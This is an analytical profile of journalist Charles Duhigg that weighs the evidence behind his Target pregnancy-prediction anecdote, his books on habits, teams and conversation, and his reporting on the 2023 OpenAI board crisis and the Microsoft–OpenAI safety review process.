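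Pole also needed customers he knew were pregnant, and he found them, with their due dates, in Target's baby registry. He looked at what these women bought and when. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. They bought extra-large bags of cotton balls, scent-free soap, washcloths and hand sanitizer close to delivery. Pole's model used purchases of about 25 products to give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score, according to Time's *How Target Knew a High School Girl Was Pregnant*. It also estimated a due date so Target could time its coupons.

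Some customers disliked getting baby coupons when they hadn't told Target they were pregnant, so the company began to hide the coupons among other offers, with a lawn mower next to the diapers or wineglasses next to the infant clothes. Target stopped cooperating when it learned what Duhigg was writing. He flew to its headquarters anyway and learned he was on a list of prohibited visitors.

Duhigg also pointed out that Target's revenue rose from $44 billion in 2002, when it hired Pole, to $67 billion in 2010. This is weak evidence for the model, since a retailer can grow for many reasons in eight years.

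The best-known anecdote takes up only a few paragraphs. A man complained at a Target near Minneapolis that his daughter, who was in high school, had received ads for maternity clothes and cribs. The manager apologized, then phoned a few days later to apologize again. By then the father had learned from his daughter that she was pregnant and due in August. Duhigg attributed the story to an employee who had taken part in the conversation.

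The article doesn't say what the daughter had bought or whether the model had identified her. Piatetsky blames much of the fuss that followed on a Forbes headline saying that Target had figured out a teenager's pregnancy before her father did. But Duhigg said the same thing on Fresh Air in almost the same words.

Siegel thinks it very unlikely that the model exposed the pregnancy. He argues that Target disguised its baby ads, so the mailing shouldn't have caught a father's attention. This argument is not fully convincing, because in Duhigg's account Target started disguising the ads after customers had been upset, and this mailing could have been sent before then. Siegel's other suggestion, that Target had put the daughter in the wrong marketing group, is harder to rule out.

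*Big Data* (Harford, 2014) reports a more general objection from the statistician Kaiser Fung, that nobody hears about the women who received baby coupons but weren't pregnant. Fung suspects that Target mixed its offers partly because it knew many recipients weren't expecting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Target scores 100,000 women, of whom 2,000 are pregnant. The model flags 80 percent of the pregnant women and 5 percent of the others, and Target mails coupons to everyone flagged. For comparison, suppose it had mailed coupons to the same number of women chosen at random.

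| Invented example | Women mailed | Pregnant | Not pregnant | Share pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 6,500 | 1,600 | 4,900 | about 25% |
| Chosen at random | 6,500 | 130 | 6,370 | 2% |

In this example the model is wrong about three times out of four, yet it makes 1,600 correct guesses, any of which could surprise a father. Even the random mailing reaches 130 pregnant women, so one correct guess is almost no evidence that the model is accurate. The model would still be valuable to Target, because its mailing reaches about 12 times as many pregnant women for the same postage. To judge the real model, a reader would need to know how many women it flagged and how many of them were pregnant, and Duhigg gives neither number in his article. He mentions a shopper with an 87 percent chance of being pregnant, but a Target employee made her up as an illustration.

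Retellings have added errors to the anecdote. Harford warns readers not to believe that retailers can read minds, but he writes that Target had analyzed the daughter's purchases of unscented wipes and magnesium. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 170* places the family in Atlanta, where the employee's hypothetical shopper lived.

### *Smarter Faster Better*

In his second book, Duhigg argues that people get more done by thinking harder about what is worth doing. He distrusts ordinary to-do lists because people using them are tempted to pick whatever is easiest to cross off. He told Harvard Magazine that about 20 percent of people even write down tasks they have already finished. He starts his own list the night before with the one thing that matters most, and he may add what he will do after that.

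The best-known research in the book is Project Aristotle, Google's study of its own teams, which Duhigg also described in The New York Times Magazine in 2016. The researchers examined 180 teams, 115 in engineering and 65 in sales, and compared more than 250 attributes with ratings from executives, team leaders and members, and with sales results. They found that how team members treated one another mattered more than who was on the team, though they had expected to find the right mix of people. The most important factor was psychological safety, the shared belief that members can speak up or take risks without being punished or embarrassed.

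Amy Edmondson, a Harvard professor, developed the idea of psychological safety in teams from an odd result in the 1990s. She had expected the better hospital teams to make fewer medication errors, but they reported more. She reasoned that their members were more willing to admit mistakes. Duhigg accordingly advises managers to let everyone talk, avoid interrupting, and show that they have listened.

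Project Aristotle studied only teams at Google, so it can't support Harvard Magazine's claim that psychological safety is the one element common to the most successful teams "everywhere, not just at Google." Google also listed four other factors, including dependability and clear roles. It didn't make some teams safer to see whether they improved, so people on successful teams may feel safe because their team is doing well.

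Duhigg also relied on an experiment by Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010), who gave 699 people in small groups several different tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and people in the better groups took more equal turns speaking. Woolley called the underlying ability, which is something like an I.Q. for groups, collective intelligence. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalyzed data from this research and found little support for a single general ability. Woolley and her colleagues replied, and in 2021 they published an analysis of 1,356 groups that did support one. Letting everyone speak could be good advice even if groups have no such general ability.

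### *Supercommunicators*

In his third book, Duhigg sorts conversations into three kinds. Practical conversations are about making a decision or solving a problem, emotional ones are about how people feel, and social ones are about who people are to each other and the groups they belong to. Duhigg argues that conversations go wrong when the two people are having different kinds. Someone who comes home furious at a boss may want sympathy, for example, and being offered even a sensible plan for handling the boss can make things worse. He advises noticing which kind of conversation the other person is having and matching it, after which either person can steer toward another kind.

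Duhigg cites a brain-imaging study by Beau Sievers and colleagues as evidence that good talkers bring people's thinking closer together. The researchers scanned people watching ambiguous movie clips, had them discuss the clips in small groups until they agreed on what was happening, and scanned them again. Afterward, brain activity was more alike among people in the same group. Members whom others saw as high-status talked more, and brain activity in their groups aligned less. Members who were well connected in their real social networks encouraged others to speak, and brain activity in their groups aligned more.

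The neuroscientist Antonia Hamilton (2021) has warned that in this general type of research, two brains can look synchronized simply because both people are seeing and hearing the same thing. Sievers's design partly addresses this problem, since everyone watched the same clips and the clips alone can't explain why some groups became more alike than others. But Sievers didn't assign anyone to match a partner's kind of conversation, and the well-connected members may have differed from the rest in many other ways. The study is therefore consistent with Duhigg's rule but doesn't test it.

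The evidence is stronger for his advice to ask more personal questions. Michael Kardas, Amit Kumar and Nicholas Epley ran 12 experiments with more than 1,800 people, many of whom predicted how a conversation with a stranger would go and then had it. They expected deep conversations to be more awkward than they were, and underestimated how connected they would feel. However, the participants had agreed to take part, unlike a colleague approached in an elevator.

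All three books were bestsellers, and *The Power of Habit* has appeared in 40 languages, according to the podcast host Peter Attia. Duhigg was also the founding host of Slate's podcast "How To!", which brought in experts to help listeners with their problems. His newsletter, *The Science of Better*, had more than 84,000 subscribers in October 2026.

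## Magazine features on technology and business

Duhigg left The New York Times in 2017 because he had grown tired of writing news that he "didn't think people would want to read weeks later," as he told Harvard Magazine. He felt that the quick turnaround of a daily newspaper left no room for narrative structure. His 2016 article on Google's teams, for the paper's Sunday magazine, was closer to what he wanted to do.

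In 2018, Duhigg wrote major features for The Atlantic, Wired and The New Yorker as an experiment to learn how the magazines differed. His Atlantic article was about anger in America, and his editor kept telling him to give more space to the idea and less to the narrative. By the end, Duhigg was saying the same thing. "You become what the magazine is," he told Harvard Magazine. For Wired, he wrote about Elon Musk's management of Tesla. The New Yorker suited him best. The narrative there can matter at least as much as the idea, and people may still enjoy an article five years later, after they have forgotten the event behind it. His own biography says he "writes for" the magazine, and Time calls him a writer there.

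Duhigg says his main goal in writing is to entertain, because a bored reader never reaches the idea. He also holds his reporting to a demanding standard, the "moral authority" that his first editor told him to wait for. He keeps reporting until he can explain why something happened as well as what happened. While working on *Supercommunicators*, he drove two hours to see a neurologist he had already interviewed two or three times, though he admitted he had no real reason to go in person.

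### Explaining a business through one person

Duhigg's New Yorker articles are narrative features, which explain a subject at length by following people through a story. He usually picks a person or a company whose troubles show how some part of business works. Readers will put up with a lot of finance or law if they want to know what happens to someone. But this approach can make one colorful person seem to have caused something that would have happened anyway.

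Anthony Levandowski led Google's work on self-driving cars, then left in 2016 and started a company that Uber soon bought. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, sued Uber over trade secrets and accused Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left. Duhigg planned a book about the case, but the companies settled in February 2018, so he sold the story to The New Yorker instead. He had spent a year and a half on it, and says he has never known so much more about every sentence than he put on the page. The case helps explain trade secrets because Silicon Valley depends on engineers changing jobs. They can take their experience to a competitor but not files, and it may be hard to prove which one the competitor is using. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a trade secret from Google, and President Trump pardoned him the next year.

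In 2021 Duhigg profiled Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who promoted blank-check companies. A blank-check company sells shares to the public before it owns any business, then merges with a private company, which gets onto the stock market without a conventional public offering. The promoter usually receives about a fifth of the shares for almost nothing. In a hypothetical example, investors buy 40 million shares at $10 each and the promoter gets 10 million for $25,000. If the price falls to $4 after the merger, the investors have lost 60 percent of their money, while the promoter holds shares worth $40 million. To explain why people buy, Duhigg argued that in uncertain times investors' imaginations are easily stirred, and a few financial storytellers become famous. In 2022 Palihapitiya closed two of his blank-check companies without finding anything to buy and returned the money.

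Duhigg's other features for the magazine include articles on Amazon (2019), venture capital (2020), and the technology industry's lobbying (2024). He told the venture capital story largely through the office-rental company WeWork, and the lobbying article follows the political strategist Chris Lehane.

### Microsoft and the OpenAI board crisis

In November 2023, Duhigg was finishing an article about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. "The Inside Story of Microsoft's Partnership with OpenAI" opens with a phone call in which an OpenAI executive tells Microsoft that the board will announce Altman's dismissal within 20 minutes. Microsoft had reportedly invested $13 billion in OpenAI. NextDraft's *An Open(AI) Marriage*, a newsletter item recommending the article, explains that it isn't really about the firing but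 had to start there. The crisis ended after five days, when the board took Altman back.

Duhigg reported that Microsoft's executives quickly made three plans. First, they would support Mira Murati, the OpenAI chief technology officer whom the board had made interim chief executive, and press the directors to explain or reverse their decision. If that failed, they would use Microsoft's leverage, including money it had promised but not yet paid, to get Altman back and change the board. As a last resort, they would hire Altman and his best colleagues and rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft.

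Microsoft publicly offered Altman a job, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit if he didn't return. The signatories included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had voted to fire him. This part of the article shows why the directors couldn't keep Altman out, even though they had the legal right to fire him. They answered to no investor, and Microsoft had no vote on the board. But most of the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and it depended on computing power that Microsoft supplied.

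### The safeguards

Before the crisis, Duhigg had been writing about how the two companies released AI. He described a protocol they had developed over several years, which was meant to be both ambitious and safe. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Murati wanted to release AI to people early but in limited ways, so that the companies could learn from mistakes while they were still small. Testers tried to provoke harmful answers before a product came out. Microsoft called its products "copilots" because the software only makes suggestions and a person decides what to do with them.

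This is a sensible approach, but it needs somebody with the authority to hold a product back. Later reporting casts doubt on how well that worked. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a 2025 book by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, based on insiders' accounts. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" changes to GPT-4, the company's new model. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors about a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft had run in India before the committee approved it.

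Hagey's account supports Duhigg on one point, since the companies had a joint committee that reviewed new features and didn't approve everything. But it also means that Microsoft could go ahead without the committee, and that OpenAI's board could be wrong about what the committee had decided. The India test is particularly awkward for Duhigg's article because Microsoft, whose caution he had described at length, skipped the committee.

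A similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, is much less certain. It came up in a 2024 lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that an expert on nonprofits testified that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Musk's side was paying the expert, who was asked only to assume that the facts were true.

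In a memo to the directors before the firing, Sutskever had made a related charge, accusing Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about OpenAI's deployment safety board. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in October 2025, Sutskever said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through that board. His screenshots had come from Murati, and he had never asked Kwon about it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this."

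Toner's testimony is more useful as a description of the safeguards in general. She compared making AI models to alchemy, meaning nobody has a clear way to test whether one is safe. She also said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026). Duhigg was probably right that the companies were getting more careful, but "slapdash" is hard to reconcile with a well-developed protocol, even allowing for Toner's reasons to be critical.

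### Did Altman set the directors against each other?

The most disputed claim in Duhigg's article concerns Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she published with several colleagues in October 2023, linked the release of ChatGPT to "frantic corner-cutting" and praised a competitor, Anthropic, for holding back its own chatbot. Altman objected. According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, The New York Times had already reported their quarrel during the crisis. Duhigg's article drew on a source for its account of what Altman did next.

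The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* recounts from Duhigg's article that Altman talked to other directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When the directors compared notes, they found that he had described some of them as supporting her removal when they hadn't said so. The source accused him of playing them off against each other. Altman reportedly admitted he had been "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and regarded the discussions as normal for a board. He also thought some directors were inexperienced and intimidated by their responsibilities.

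One unnamed source is weak evidence for what people said in private, especially if the source wanted to justify the firing, but the claim has held up fairly well. Tasha McCauley, another director who voted to fire Altman, gave a similar account in testimony that the jury heard in May 2026. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her account that Altman had lied to another director about whether McCauley intended to remove Toner. Her testimony may not be independent of Duhigg's article, since she could have been his source or told the source about the incident. Still, she was under oath and describing her own position, which Altman had supposedly misreported.

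Sutskever said in his deposition that he thought Toner's paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He discussed her possible departure with Altman and "at least at one point" supported it. So Altman did not invent all the opposition to Toner, though if McCauley is right, he exaggerated it by claiming a second director's support.

The deposition also shows that the quarrel can't have been the only reason for the firing. Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, but it didn't seem feasible to him until several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam." His 52-page memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, which is close to what Duhigg's source said about the directors. Sutskever sent it only to the three independent directors, Toner,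 McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear" if he heard about them. This fits Duhigg's report that the directors acted quickly and without warning because they feared Altman would stop them.

The memo is weaker evidence against Altman than its length suggests. Murati supplied most of the screenshots and many of the stories, some of which she had heard from others. Sutskever believed her and didn't check with the people involved. When the lawyer asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. Murati has since testified that Altman "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, so at least the general complaint no longer depends on Sutskever.

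Altman's complaint about the board also has some support. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. When he testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. These ties make his criticism of Altman a little more believable, but they are also a reason to be careful with his criticism of the board.

He also described a part of the crisis that Microsoft's executives would not have seen. That weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and said the other directors were much more open to it. The talks were very short and ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

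The directors have since given broader reasons for the firing. Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in an interview that Fortune (2024) described as her first extensive remarks on the subject. McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", including resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. She also testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. Hagey adds that directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he didn't benefit from it.

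Altman had said he looked forward to an investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. In its March 2024 summary, OpenAI attributed the firing to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety. But the two are not fully separate. McCauley argued that a nonprofit board can't oversee a company if it doubts what the chief executive tells it, and two of the things the board had reason to doubt concerned safety reviews.

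The New Yorker returned to Altman in April 2026 with an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial the same month. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI in May and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman or whether Duhigg's source was right about him, because the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission.

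### His own views on AI, and his talks

Duhigg's Microsoft article is mainly about what other people think of AI. His own opinions are easier to find in interviews, and they mostly concern conversation, the subject of his third book. In Masters of Scale's *Why AI conversations are always one-sided*, he argued that people can't connect with a chatbot as they do with another person. When someone tells a friend something, part of the reward is seeing the friend be impressed, get angry or laugh. People don't believe they can make an AI proud or hurt its feelings, so that part of the reward is missing.

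Duhigg made a similar argument about trust. Someone who confides in a friend takes a risk, and feels closer to the friend who could have judged them but didn't. A chatbot doesn't choose kindness over judgment in this way. He compared it to a safe, which people trust with their valuables but don't feel close to, and to a diary that asks questions.

His host, the AI researcher Rana el Kaliouby, confides in ChatGPT and agreed that she uses it rather like a journal. But she is one person, and Duhigg's argument depends on what users in general believe. It wouldn't apply to someone who thinks a chatbot cares what they say.

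Duhigg is less certain about whether AI could be conscious. He described the thought experiment of a man in a box who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions in books, without understanding the language. Some philosophers would call the whole box conscious and others wouldn't, and he said he didn't know who was right. He also said he would rather talk to his family than to ChatGPT.

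Duhigg uses Anthropic's Claude to look for studies and to suggest questions he hasn't thought of. He said some of what it finds is smart and some isn't, and he doesn't rely on it to tell him what is interesting. He also thinks a chatbot could help someone rehearse a difficult conversation, even if it is bad at predicting what the other person will say. In *Charles Duhigg on How to Build New Habits for the AI Era*, a February 2024 episode of Microsoft's WorkLab podcast, his main advice was to be able to say clearly what you want, whether to a person or an AI.

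Duhigg also gives paid talks. His speakers' bureau, the Harry Walker Agency, lists Google and Microsoft among the organizations he has spoken to, along with business schools, hospitals and a science teachers' association. Most of the lectures it offers are based on his books. The agency advertises one, about Target, by claiming that the company's model was so precise that it could identify pregnant shoppers, sometimes before their parents knew. Duhigg's article gave no figures to support that claim.
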